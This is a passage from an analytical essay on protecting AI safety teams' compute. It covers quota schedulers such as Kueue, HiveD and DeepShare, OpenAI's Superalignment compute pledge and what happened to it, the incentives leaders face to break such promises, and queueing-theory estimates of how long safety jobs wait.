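Runway enforces its guarantees with Kueue, a free program that works with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The process has five steps.

When a researcher submits a job, Kueue first holds it before any part of it starts and compares its request with the team's unused quota. Under the rules in Kueue's *Cluster Queue*, the job can go ahead if the request fits. If it doesn't, a team with permission to borrow can use other teams' unused quota, up to a set limit. Kant then checks whether enough chips are physically free, so a job within its quota may still have to wait.

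Runway uses two kinds of priority. The first orders the jobs waiting to start. Kafonek and Dorsey's example gives a training run 1,000 and a routine evaluation 500, so a single project that copied it would put routine evaluations behind training whenever both were in the same queue. The second determines how readily Kubernetes will evict a running job, with 0 for jobs on reserved chips and about −500 for borrowers. Safety teams therefore need their own queue, with the right to recall their chips from any borrower, more than they need a high priority number.

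The same accounting also makes lending possible. In Kafonek and Dorsey's example, one team has reserved 80 GPUs and uses 64, another has reserved 40 and uses 24, and a third has reserved 32 and uses none. The shared queue can borrow the remaining 16, 16 and 32, or 64 in all. Kueue records which team's quota each borrowed GPU comes from, so it can track how many to return to each team.

If the third team submits a job for all 32 of its GPUs while others are borrowing them, the scheduler has to choose which borrowers' jobs to preempt, or stop. Kueue considers jobs from borrowing queues first, then those with the lowest priority, and then those that started most recently, which usually have the least work to lose. Kant stops a distributed training job as a whole, because its parts can't continue without one another. Recovering 32 GPUs from a distributed job that is using 48 would therefore stop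 work on all 48.

If the capability teams used the safety teams' 15 idle blocks as part of one 95-block training run, the safety teams could recover them only by halting the whole run, which leaders would be very reluctant to allow. A project could avoid this conflict by lending safety chips only to smaller jobs.

The last step is recovery. At Runway, the owner's job can take 20 to 30 minutes to start running after preemption begins, because programs need time to shut down and one eviction may set off others. That delay would add about 1% to the length of a two-day evaluation. The borrowers' jobs go back into the queue and later restart from their last checkpoints.

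Runway's experience with preemption is more encouraging than the Shanghai engineers' verdict, but doesn't contradict it. Runway's engineers had to build frequent checkpointing and automatic restarts, and persuade researchers to accept interruptions on the shared queue. They also keep critical training runs on reserved chips. Borrowed chips suit monitoring even less than they suit large training runs. *ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for lending GPUs between models, notes that training jobs typically tolerate minutes of interruption, while a model answering live requests must be running again within seconds and may hold requests that nobody can repeat. A project should therefore run its monitors entirely within the guaranteed share.

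Even under a well-run scheduler, a quota entitles a team to chips but doesn't limit how long it waits for them. *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026) points out that Kueue and Slurm, another common scheduler, admit jobs by simple rules of thumb with no formal guarantee of performance. If administrators promise more chips than the cluster has, Kueue may also admit a job that never starts, and Kafonek and Dorsey found such cases very confusing to diagnose. Runway now automatically blocks any change that would take total reservations above its fixed capacity.

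### Enough chips in the wrong places

A team can have free chips within its quota and still be unable to use them, because many jobs need chips that are close together and an ordinary quota counts all chips equally, wherever they are. In an example from *HiveD* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2020), a job runs 40% slower when its chips are on different switches inside a machine, and five times slower when they are in different machines.

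A pool might have two machines with four chips each, and the safety team and a capability team might each have a quota of four chips. The capability team is running four one-chip jobs, two on each machine because earlier jobs finished at different times. The safety team then submits a job that needs four neighboring chips. It is entitled to all four free chips, but only two are on each machine.

The safety team can wait for two jobs on the same machine to finish, or it can split its own job across both machines. If the job takes 10 hours on one machine and the fivefold slowdown applies, it will take 50 hours across two. Waiting is faster unless the wait is longer than 40 hours. With a private four-chip machine, the team could have started at once.

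A team can wait longer in a shared cluster than it would in a private cluster made up of its own share, which Zhao and colleagues call a "sharing anomaly". They found it in real shared clusters, where some users were going back to private machines because of it. It also appeared with all three advanced schedulers they tested, and they put the extra delay at up to 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. In a simulation based on two months of jobs from a 2,232-GPU cluster with 11 teams, the extra delay under heavy load exceeded 8,000 minutes, or more than five days.

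HiveD fixes this by reserving groups of neighboring chips, called cells, instead of a number of chips. A cell can be a single chip, a pair on one switch, four chips attached to one processor, a whole machine or a rack of machines. Each larger cell divides into equal smaller ones, known as buddies. When a job needs a small cell, HiveD first looks for a free cell of that size and splits a larger one only if there is none. When the job ends, HiveD merges free buddies back into larger cells. This keeps as many large cells intact as possible.

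In the two-machine example, each team would reserve one four-chip cell. When the first capability job arrives, HiveD splits one machine into two pairs, and one of those pairs into single chips. The second job takes the other chip in that pair, and the last two jobs fill the second pair. All four jobs are now on the same machine, so the safety team's four-chip job can start immediately on the other. While that machine is idle, low-priority jobs can borrow it, but HiveD will evict them when the safety team asks for its cell.

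Zhao and colleagues prove that this method can meet any request within a team's reservation if the reservations fit the cluster to begin with. HiveD removed the anomaly both in tests on 96 GPUs and in the larger simulation. In the 96-GPU tests, jobs also waited much less than they would have in private clusters. Microsoft had used HiveD for over a year on more than 1,000 GPUs. The simulation also gives capability teams a reason to want the safety teams in the pool. When the researchers removed two large teams that were doing worse than they would have on private machines, along with their 37% of the quota, the other nine teams waited significantly longer in the smaller cluster.

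A safety team would have to decide in advance which cells to reserve. If it reserved 200 single chips, it would have no claim to 200 chips located near each other. Evaluations can run on scattered chips, but a large alignment run can't, so the guarantee would need to include some large cells.

Fragmentation is still a problem in much bigger clusters. At Alibaba, where each network switch serves roughly 256 to 512 GPUs, Li and colleagues counted how many more 256-GPU jobs the cluster could accept. On Nvidia's H20 chips, it had room for 15 if each job could spread across switches, but only four if each had to stay under a single switch. On the A100, the same restriction reduced the number from three to zero. Alibaba's engineers move running jobs together to free whole machines, which reduced the number of partly filled machines by 20.2% in a replay of two months of work. But departments have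 marked 40% of tasks as too important to move.

### Measuring whether a team gets its share

HiveD makes a reservation usable, but the pool also needs a way to decide whose claim comes first when several teams are short of chips. DeepShare, a scheduler from September 2026, does this with a running score for each team. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DeepShare*, call the score the Quota Assurance Degree and define it as

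*Q* = *A* / min(*q*, *D*)

where *A* is the number of guaranteed chips the team has received, *q* is its quota, and *D* is the number of guaranteed chips it currently wants. If the team wants none, the score is 1. Borrowed chips don't count towards *A*, so a scheduler can't make up for a broken guarantee by offering the team leftovers.

With a quota of 20 blocks, the safety teams would score as follows.

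| Guaranteed blocks wanted | Guaranteed blocks received | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 20 | 20/20 = 1 |
| 35 | 12 | 12/20 = 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The denominator is the smaller of quota and demand so that a team can't gain priority by asking for 200 blocks when its quota is 20, and so that it doesn't look neglected merely because it has left some of its quota unused.

Suppose the safety teams hold 12 blocks of their quota of 20, the capability teams hold 72 of their 80, and both want their full quotas. Each side is eight blocks short, and borrowers hold the remaining 16. The safety teams score 0.6 (12/20) and the capability teams 0.9 (72/80), so DeepShare considers safety jobs first when it takes chips back from borrowers. The formula reflects the fact that a shortfall of the same size hurts a small team more.

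DeepShare updates the scores every 50 milliseconds and smooths them so that it doesn't react to every brief dip. Each smoothed score is 30% of the current value plus 70% of the previous smoothed score. If the safety teams' score drops from 1 to 0.6, their smoothed score is 0.88 after one update and about 0.80 after two. Among teams with similar scores, DeepShare first runs the jobs it predicts will finish soon. It never preempts a guaranteed job, and it can put two jobs on one GPU if it predicts that they won't slow each other down much.

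Wang and colleagues tested the design by replaying two records of real jobs in a simulator. The first covered 23,859 jobs from 2020 but had no team quotas, so the researchers invented them. On this record, DeepShare kept the GPUs 70.6% busy, compared with 54.5% for Lucid, the best competing scheduler. The second record covered 3,200 jobs from a university cluster with 219 GPUs and included the cluster's actual quotas. On this record, a scheduler that enforced fixed quotas and took jobs in order of arrival averaged a score of 1, but jobs waited 27 hours on average. DeepShare also averaged 1, and its jobs waited under 20 minutes on average.

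That comparison probably overstates DeepShare's advantage. Under the university's fixed monthly quotas, the actual wait averaged about 74 minutes, though the average score was only 0.75. A reduction from 74 minutes to under 20 is still large, especially with better protection for each team.

In the test most relevant to safety teams, the researchers switched off every use of the score. The proportion of time in which teams received at least 95% of what they were due fell from about 92% to 66%, and the average score of the worst-served team fell from about 0.95 to 0.81. Yet the GPUs stayed about as busy as before, and sometimes slightly busier. A project could therefore enforce a guarantee with very little loss of utilization, but leaders who watched only utilization would not notice if the guarantee stopped working.

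Wang and colleagues also ran 50 jobs on a real cluster of 16 A100s. Lending alone reduced the average wait from 705 seconds under fixed quotas to 444. The full system, which also put two jobs on some GPUs, reduced it to 233 seconds, compared with 691 for fixed quotas with the same kind of GPU sharing. Teams received at least 95% of what they were due 93% of the time. Most of the exceptions occurred during bursts of demand or just after preemptions.

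These are good results for a small cluster, but the test could not capture some of the conditions at a frontier project. Over three-quarters of the jobs used one GPU and none used more than four, so stopping a borrower never meant stopping a run on thousands of chips. The batch finished in under 75 minutes even with fixed quotas, while an important alignment run might last weeks. Putting two jobs on one GPU would also help less at a frontier project, because large language models tend to fill the GPU's memory. Li and colleagues found that Alibaba's departments rarely share GPUs. Wang and colleagues consider their physical results most applicable to clusters of tens to low hundreds of GPUs and leave larger distributed training for future work.

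The score counts chips regardless of where they are, which is a weakness at that scale. A safety team whose job ran at a fifth of its proper speed because its machines were scattered would still score 1. A large project would also need something like HiveD's cells.

### Who can change the rules

The main objection to a guaranteed share is that whoever administers the scheduler can change it. At Runway, a team's quota is an entry in a configuration file. *How to Set Up Virtual Clusters*, part of the manual for Microsoft's OpenPAI, which uses HiveD, shows that HiveD's reservations are also set in a configuration file. Older documentation for Kueue advises letting only administrators create the objects that hold quotas. This restriction is sensible, because quotas would soon stop working if every team could edit its own, but it means that the safety teams' guarantee is controlled by administrators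 who don't work for them.

None of the technical protections help against those people. HiveD's proof takes the reservations as given, so it still holds after an administrator cuts the safety teams' reservation in half. DeepShare's score doesn't detect such a cut either. If someone lowers the safety quota from 20 blocks to 10 and the evaluators, who want 35, receive 10, their score is 10/10, or 1. An auditor who checked only the score would conclude that the project was fully keeping its promise.

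The change might also take effect slowly. Kafonek and Dorsey note that when an administrator reduces a quota, Kueue generally leaves running jobs alone and applies the new limit as new jobs arrive. This protects an alignment run in progress, but the team could spend weeks on that run before discovering that its next one will not fit within the smaller quota.

Defenders of the pool can reply that auditors can read a log of such changes. Runway's engineers already review changes to how machines are divided between research and customer service, line by line, before the changes take effect. A single project could go further and require the safety teams' consent for any change to their quota, including changes by administrators. Auditors would then check both the score and whether the quota still matched the original promise. This would work only if administrators could not bypass the review,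 but they usually need to be able to in an emergency.

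## Whether safety compute survives a shortage

A chip shortage is the emergency most likely to test a guarantee, because demand far exceeds supply and leaders may move chips between teams. The best-documented test of such a promise was at OpenAI, which pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new safety effort in July 2023 and disbanded the team at the center of that effort ten months later.

### What OpenAI promised

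The new team, called Superalignment, aimed to find a way within four years to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the compute pledge in two ways. The opening lines announce the team and dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to "this effort". Later, the company dedicates the same 20%, "over the next four years", to the problem of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI calls the new team its main research bet but expects many teams to contribute.

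OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and none of what it secured later. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN 14*, a newsletter issue from that month, left out this limit and described a team "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". OpenAI also gave no schedule. One person familiar with the team's work told Fortune's AI editor that nobody ever explained how to calculate the amount. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the last.

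The choice makes a large difference. Suppose OpenAI had 100 blocks of chips in July 2023 and its total doubled every year, giving it 1,500 block-years of computing over the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Blocks in each of the four years | Total block-years | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
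| Most of it in the last year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | 1.3% |

OpenAI's promise, which people remember as 20%, comes to about 5% of the company's computing even on the most generous reading. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team one block in 100 until July 2026 and still been on schedule.

### What happened to the chips

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

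Most details about the team's chips come from about six people who spoke to Kahn anonymously because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. According to them, the team got its computing power through OpenAI's regular budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter, and never received close to 20% of the July 2023 stock of chips. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for new projects, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team did publish experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said a lack of chips had prevented it from pursuing more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

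His sources disagree about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the fight over Altman's firing. Another disputed this and said the team had had these problems from the start. Both could be true, but they suggest different causes. The first account suggests that the team suffered because it lost Sutskever, its co-leader and the only member with enough standing in the company to win arguments about its allocation. The second suggests that OpenAI was failing to deliver the compute even while he sat on the board.

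In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Mowshowitz (who blogs as thezvi) quotes in *OpenAI #16*. In it, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said the team actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and by this account she told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

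Tech Brew repeats the figure and the point about old hardware, but takes both from the same investigation. The New Yorker's four sources may also overlap with Kahn's six, so the number of independent witnesses is unclear.

The 1–2% is also a share of a different total than the pledge used. If OpenAI's 100 blocks had become 200 by the time these people were describing, 2% would be four blocks, one fewer than the 5%-a-year reading requires. If their testimony is accurate, OpenAI fell far short of what nearly everyone had understood it to promise, but it may still have kept the loosest version of that promise.

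In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI defended itself by writing that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company and that it was still honoring it. Altman also publicly reaffirmed the "at least 20%" pledge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The original announcement partly supports OpenAI's company-wide reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence and described OpenAI's work on the safety of current models, misuse and bias as additional. OpenAI's later reading is therefore broader than either wording of the pledge.

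### What a cluster or a quota would have changed

The Superalignment team had an allocation in a budget that leaders rewrote every three months. It had no dedicated cluster or guaranteed share, so its experience is evidence against vague promises more than against either arrangement, though it does show which parts of each would have mattered.

A dedicated cluster's visibility protects it only once the machines arrive. According to the testimony, OpenAI's leaders never had to take compute back from the team, because they had not handed it over. The disagreement about dates therefore matters. If the five sources are right, a cluster delivered in the summer of 2023 might have kept the team supplied through the following winter, since the team would have kept its machines after losing its advocate. If the other source is right, the cluster would probably have arrived much too small or not at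 all.

A leader could also have given the safety teams the company's oldest hardware and truthfully said that they had their own cluster. Machines that no other team wants are the easiest to give away. If an old chip does a third of the work of a new one, 20 old blocks do less work than seven new ones. A promise of separate machines, like a quota, has to specify the generation of chip, and it also has to include a date for replacing the machines.

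A quota in a common pool would at least have settled the question of measurement, because an administrator has to enter a number for each kind of chip. But that number would presumably have come from the same quarterly budget. If the budget allowed two blocks and the team received two, DeepShare's score would have been a perfect 1.

The pool would have helped more with the flex requests. Its scheduler would have lent idle chips automatically, without a vice president's approval, so the team could have used spare capacity at night or between large runs. During a shortage there is very little spare capacity, and the team would have been limited to its quota again.

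Neither owning computers nor holding a guaranteed share of a common pool would have kept the team in existence, so its claim to the chips would have survived only if someone outside management held it.

### The slowdown of August 2026

Two years later, OpenAI gave safety work priority during the slowdown that followed the Hugging Face break-in and the company's August 7 warning about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as required by its preparedness framework, OpenAI's written policy on severe risks from its models.

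OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned training run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, and some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on September 1. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads were still paused, waiting for OpenAI to move them into its new secure environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work.

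So safety teams can get first claim on a scarce resource without owning a cluster or holding a fixed share. But this was an easier test than a shortage of chips, because the scarce resources were places in secure environments and engineers' time. With its largest run on hold, OpenAI probably had more free chips than usual, and nobody had to stop a profitable job to make room for an alignment experiment. OpenAI is also the only source for the order in which workloads migrated, and it doesn't say how many safety workloads moved or how long they waited.

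A written rule that makes capability work wait for safety work may protect some safety compute better than a guaranteed percentage does. When a large run can't restart until evaluators and security engineers have finished, the person in charge of that run wants them to have whatever they need. Nothing at OpenAI in 2023 waited in this way for the Superalignment team's results. But such a rule would protect only the work it requires, chiefly evaluations, monitoring and security. A project could follow it for years while neglecting research on how to align much more capable models.

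Altman made another promise in September, when he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to take in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI links them to a different promise, its agreement under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements are only a first phase, so OpenAI may still expand the evaluators' access.

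Once again, a narrower arrangement followed a broad promise, but outsiders will find this arrangement much easier to check than the Superalignment pledge. ITPro reports that the assessors may use checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with the tools and compute for independent testing. OpenAI can refuse to confirm a finding that rests on conversations with employees, but Apollo can then make the refusal public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes a procedure for disputes.

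### Why a sincere promise gives way

Leaders who break a promise of compute may have meant it when they made it. Suppose a leader divides 100 blocks, giving *x* to safety work and the rest to capability work, and values the result as

*V* = *s* ln *x* + *c* ln(100 − *x*)

where *s* and *c* are the weights that the leader puts on safety and capability. The logarithms mean that each extra block adds less than the one before. The best division is *x* = 100*s*/(*s* + *c*). With *s* = 1 and *c* = 4, this gives 20 blocks, and the leader promises 20 in good faith.

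Then a competitor releases a better model, and *c* rises to 9. The leader cares about safety as much as before, since *s* has not changed, but would now like to halve the safety teams' share to 10 blocks, which is the new best division. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

Whether the leader goes ahead depends on what the leader would lose by breaking the promise. On the scale of *V*, cutting the share from 20 blocks to 10 is worth about 0.37. In a worse shortage, with *c* at 19, the best share falls to five blocks and the cut is worth about 1.88, five times as much. The numbers are invented, but in any model of this kind the temptation grows as the shortage worsens. A penalty big enough for an ordinary shortage may therefore fail in a severe one. A leader loses more by seizing a cluster than by editing a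 quota, unless someone else has to agree to the edit.

A shortage may raise *s* too. Developers tend to have the fewest chips to spare when they are training their most capable model, which is also when they most need to test it. But a delayed release loses the developer money and standing that week, whereas a missed alignment result may do no visible damage for years. A leader under pressure can easily give the delay more weight without deciding that safety matters less.

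A promise of compute also benefits a company before the company has to keep it. Researchers decide whether to join or stay when they hear the promise, and Leike told The New Yorker that the Superalignment effort was "a pretty effective retention tool" (quoted by Mowshowitz). The company has to provide the compute later, in each quarterly budget, and the decision may fall to a manager who never made the promise and thinks it unrealistic, as Murati reportedly did.

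Leaders may also change their minds about which research is worth doing. Kahn reports that after Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models in development much more than theoretical work for future ones. If they believed this, they had a reason to move chips away from Superalignment even without a shortage. A guarantee would have protected research that the company's leaders thought less promising. Opponents of guarantees see such protection as a way to keep funding a mistake, while supporters see it as the purpose of a guarantee, because leaders under commercial pressure may misjudge safety research.

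Lawsuits might discourage companies from breaking their promises of compute. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its monitoring and secure test environments, broke its own internal policies, and put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on these claims, and a promise of chips differs from a claim about monitoring. But if judges treat misleading safety assurances as unlawful, companies will have to word their compute pledges more carefully and may have to keep them. The threat of lawsuits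 would help less in a single project, because governments and international organizations often have some immunity.

### A project without domestic rivals

A single project would change both the temptation to break a promise and the penalty for doing so.

The temptation should weaken if one project does all the frontier development in a country, because no domestic competitor's release could then push *c* from 4 to 9. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI slowed down in August 2026. Each week that OpenAI held back its largest run gave competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's chief scientist called for international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in a piece also titled *An Alien Mind*, sums up the position: OpenAI will hold back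 further scaling by itself when it has to, but it can't solve the problem alone.

A single project could still face pressure to cut safety compute from foreign competitors, or from a president or minister who wanted results before an election. Teams inside the project might also race each other, as Forethought warns. Kahn's sources on Superalignment describe an internal power struggle, and The New Yorker's describe chips going to profitable work. Neither group mainly blames rival labs. Competition is part of the reason for favoring profitable work, but a monopoly would also have paying customers or government departments that wanted more computing power.

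The penalty would probably weaken too, because staff who resigned could not take their skills to a rival. Mowshowitz quotes The New Yorker's account of an early OpenAI plan to raise money by setting governments against one another. Executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting, and one person who objected at the time said the risk of losing staff mattered more to Altman than the risk of war. (Brockman says he was not serious about the idea.) The threat was credible because AI researchers can find similar work elsewhere. Dario Amodei and several colleagues, for example, left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic. A researcher who left a single project would have to give up frontier work, or move abroad if the project's security rules allowed it.

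Safety staff would still have some power if enough of them were willing to resign together and end their careers in the field. A company that loses its safety researchers can hire replacements from its competitors, but a single project would already employ most of the people who know how to do the job, so it might take a long time to replace them.

Resignations have been more effective at preventing decisions than at reversing them. Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 did not get the Superalignment team any more chips. The company disbanded the team, and Altman repeated the compute pledge a few months later.

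People who resign can also appeal to the public without finding another employer. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left and published an essay on the company's safety culture, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses at length. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* describes how a series of such departures got politicians' attention. Nate Soares, who campaigns against building superintelligence, had arranged to meet one member of Congress, but about six came and asked him how much time was left.

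This route depends on former employees being free to speak. In 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back the vested shares of anyone who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about the clause, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing the paperwork. A national project could classify its work, so a former employee who described a broken compute promise might face prosecution instead of a financial loss. A single project would then have less reason than a company to break its promises, but it would also face far weaker consequences for breaking them. It would probably need firmer guarantees than today's companies do, and someone outside management to enforce them.

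### Letting leaders decide by need

Some of the problems with guarantees come from fixing an amount in advance, whether as a number of machines or a percentage of the pool. There are good reasons to let the project's leaders instead give each team the compute its current work requires.

Safety staff may not be able to use a large fixed share. The New Yorker put the potential value of the compute in OpenAI's pledge at more than a billion dollars. For a team of 25, that is more than $40 million per person, or $10 million a year for four years. Few researchers can design enough worthwhile experiments to use that much compute, and the remaining chips would sit idle or run jobs of little value while other teams waited.

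OpenAI said in 2023 that its Superalignment team would first build an automated alignment researcher, about as capable as a person, and then use "vast amounts of compute" to run its work at scale. If that succeeds, the number of human researchers no longer limits how many chips a team can use. A 20% share may be too much before then and too little afterwards. The size of a team also depends on how many chips it expects to get. A manager who can't count on computing power won't hire people to use it, and leaders can then cite the team's small size as proof that it needs little.

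Relabeling is a more serious problem for any fixed percentage, because a target gives leaders a reason to stretch the definition of safety. If a 100-block project used 60 blocks for monitored inference, monitors with OpenAI's 20% overhead would use another 12. A project required to spend 20 blocks on safety could count those 12, add eight for evaluations that it would have run before release anyway, and meet its target without giving alignment researchers any chips. This accounting would be honest, because monitoring and evaluation are safety work. OpenAI's company-wide reading of its 2023 pledge would permit it.

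A fixed share can also become the most that safety teams get. In August 2026 OpenAI's safety teams needed first place in the queue for several weeks and a halt to some of the riskiest runs, and a fifth of the chips would have given them neither. The four outside assessors don't have a fixed percentage either. OpenAI says it gives them access "based on what each evaluation needs", which is sensible for small teams with a defined task.

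This approach is weak because somebody has to decide what a team needs. OpenAI's flex system allocated chips by need. A team described a new project, and senior managers decided whether it deserved the chips. According to the accounts Kahn collected, they nearly always rejected Superalignment's projects. They may have been right about some of them, but they were also responsible for the other uses of the chips, so each refusal helped them meet their own goals.

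Discretion works well when leaders and safety teams agree about the danger, as they seem to have done after the Hugging Face attack. When they disagree, the safety teams have no rule to appeal to. A team that receives only 12 of its guaranteed 20 blocks can show a board that the project has broken its word, but a team with no guarantee can show only that its requests were repeatedly refused.

A project could improve on this by giving the decision to someone not responsible for release dates and requiring a written reason for every refusal. The board would then have a record of what the safety teams asked for, what they received and who turned them down.

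## The cost in idle chips and waiting jobs

Leaders who prefer to allocate chips by need can object that a guarantee leaves expensive machines idle. Safety teams can reply that some idleness is useful because a job can start immediately only if a chip is free. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how much waiting a given amount of idleness prevents.

### How long a job waits

In the 100-block project, suppose that each safety job uses one block for ten hours on average. Jobs arrive at random, 1.6 an hour, which keeps 16 blocks busy on average. In 1917 A. K. Erlang, a Danish engineer who worked on telephone exchanges, published a way to calculate the average wait in such a system:

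*W* = *P* × *S* / (*c* − *a*)

Here *S* is the average length of a job, *c* is the number of blocks, *a* is the average number that the jobs keep busy, and *P* is the probability that a new job finds every block taken. The expression for *P*, now known as the Erlang C formula, is

*P* = *F* / (*G* + *F*)

where *F* = (*a*^*c* / *c*!) × *c* / (*c* − *a*), and *G* is the sum of *a*^*k* / *k*! for every whole number *k* from 0 to *c* − 1.

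If the safety teams own 20 blocks, their load is 16/20, or 80%. *P* is 0.256, so the average wait is 0.256 × 10/(20 − 16) = 0.64 hours, or about 38 minutes. If all teams share the 100 blocks at the same 80% load, *P* falls to 0.0196 and the average wait falls to 0.0196 × 10/(100 − 80) = 0.0098 hours, or about 35 seconds.

The project has 20 idle blocks on average whether or not it pools its computers. With separate clusters, four of them belong to the safety teams and 16 to the capability teams, and neither side can use the other's. This hurts the safety teams far more. Capability jobs would wait about 80 seconds on their own 80 blocks, so pooling saves them less than a minute, while it saves safety jobs more than half an hour. To get the wait down to 35 seconds without pooling, the safety teams would need 27 blocks instead of 20.

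A project could also use pooling to keep more of its chips busy. At 90% load, jobs would wait an average of about 13 minutes in the 100-block pool, compared with two and three-quarter hours on a separate 20-block cluster.

### When the pool is full

A frontier project probably won't leave 20 blocks idle for long, because capability researchers can nearly always find another experiment to run. Suppose their jobs, which also average ten hours, fill every block the safety teams aren't using. The scheduler gives safety jobs first claim on any block that comes free, but it doesn't interrupt running jobs.

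Every safety job now has to wait, so *P* is 1. In a pool of 100 blocks, one comes free every six minutes on average, and a safety job waits an average of 10/(100 − 16) = 0.119 hours, or about seven minutes. That is still much shorter than the 38 minutes on a separate cluster.

The ranking reverses when a long training run takes 80 of the blocks. None of them will come free for weeks, so having first claim on them doesn't help. One of the other 20 comes free every half hour, and the average wait is 10/(20 − 16) = 2.5 hours.

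| Arrangement | Blocks that safety jobs can get | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams own 20 blocks, 80% load | 20 | 26% | 38 minutes |
| Everyone shares 100 blocks, 80% load | 100 | 2% | 35 seconds |
| Shared pool always full, safety jobs go first | 100 | 100% | 7 minutes |
| Training run holds 80 blocks, the other 20 always full, safety jobs go first | 20 | 100% | 2.5 hours |

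Safety jobs get 20 blocks both on the separate cluster and in the pool with the long training run, and in either case a job that has to wait is delayed by 2.5 hours on average. But only about one job in four has to wait on the separate cluster, because four blocks are usually idle. In the pool, capability jobs are already using those four blocks.

Training runs of this size are realistic. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a run at ByteDance that used more than 9,600 GPUs, over half of the cluster, for more than a month. The choice between separate computers and guaranteed shares therefore depends partly on how much of the year a project spends on such runs.

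### What preemption changes

Suppose the safety teams can stop borrowers' jobs whenever the teams hold fewer than 20 blocks. Even if the training run is exempt, the average wait for safety jobs drops from 2.5 hours back to 38 minutes, because they wait only for one another. This assumes instant evictions. If each eviction took 20 to 30 minutes, as at Runway, the average wait would be somewhat over an hour, because blocks do no work during an eviction.

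Without the long run, preemption would make the full pool clearly better than a separate cluster. Safety jobs would get their first 20 blocks by evicting other jobs, and could then take the next free block anywhere in the pool. If evictions were instant, the average wait would be a minute or two.

Preemption also uses up some of the computing time that lending saves. With four of the safety teams' 20 blocks on loan on average, safety jobs would take back about 1.2 blocks an hour. If each eviction takes 25 minutes, about half a block is out of use at any time. If borrowers save their work hourly, each eviction also loses half an hour of work on average, equivalent to another 0.6 blocks. The four lent blocks therefore do about three blocks' worth of useful work. By this estimate, a separate cluster that never lent its chips would deprive the project of about 3% of its computing if the cluster's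 load stayed near 80%. On the quiet day when the safety teams use only five blocks, it would waste 15%.

The rules of preemption can matter as much as the right to preempt. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* that a job at Meta can be preempted only after it has run for two hours, so that even the lowest-priority jobs make some progress. In the example, a lent block would stay on loan for a little over three hours on average before a safety job needed it. Two hours of protection would cover much of that time, and an evaluator who asked for a block just after a borrower had started could wait nearly two hours. Kueue's rule is almost the opposite, since it stops the newest jobs first. Both rules are reasonable ways to protect borrowers, but the owner waits longer under Meta's.

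### Where the assumptions fail

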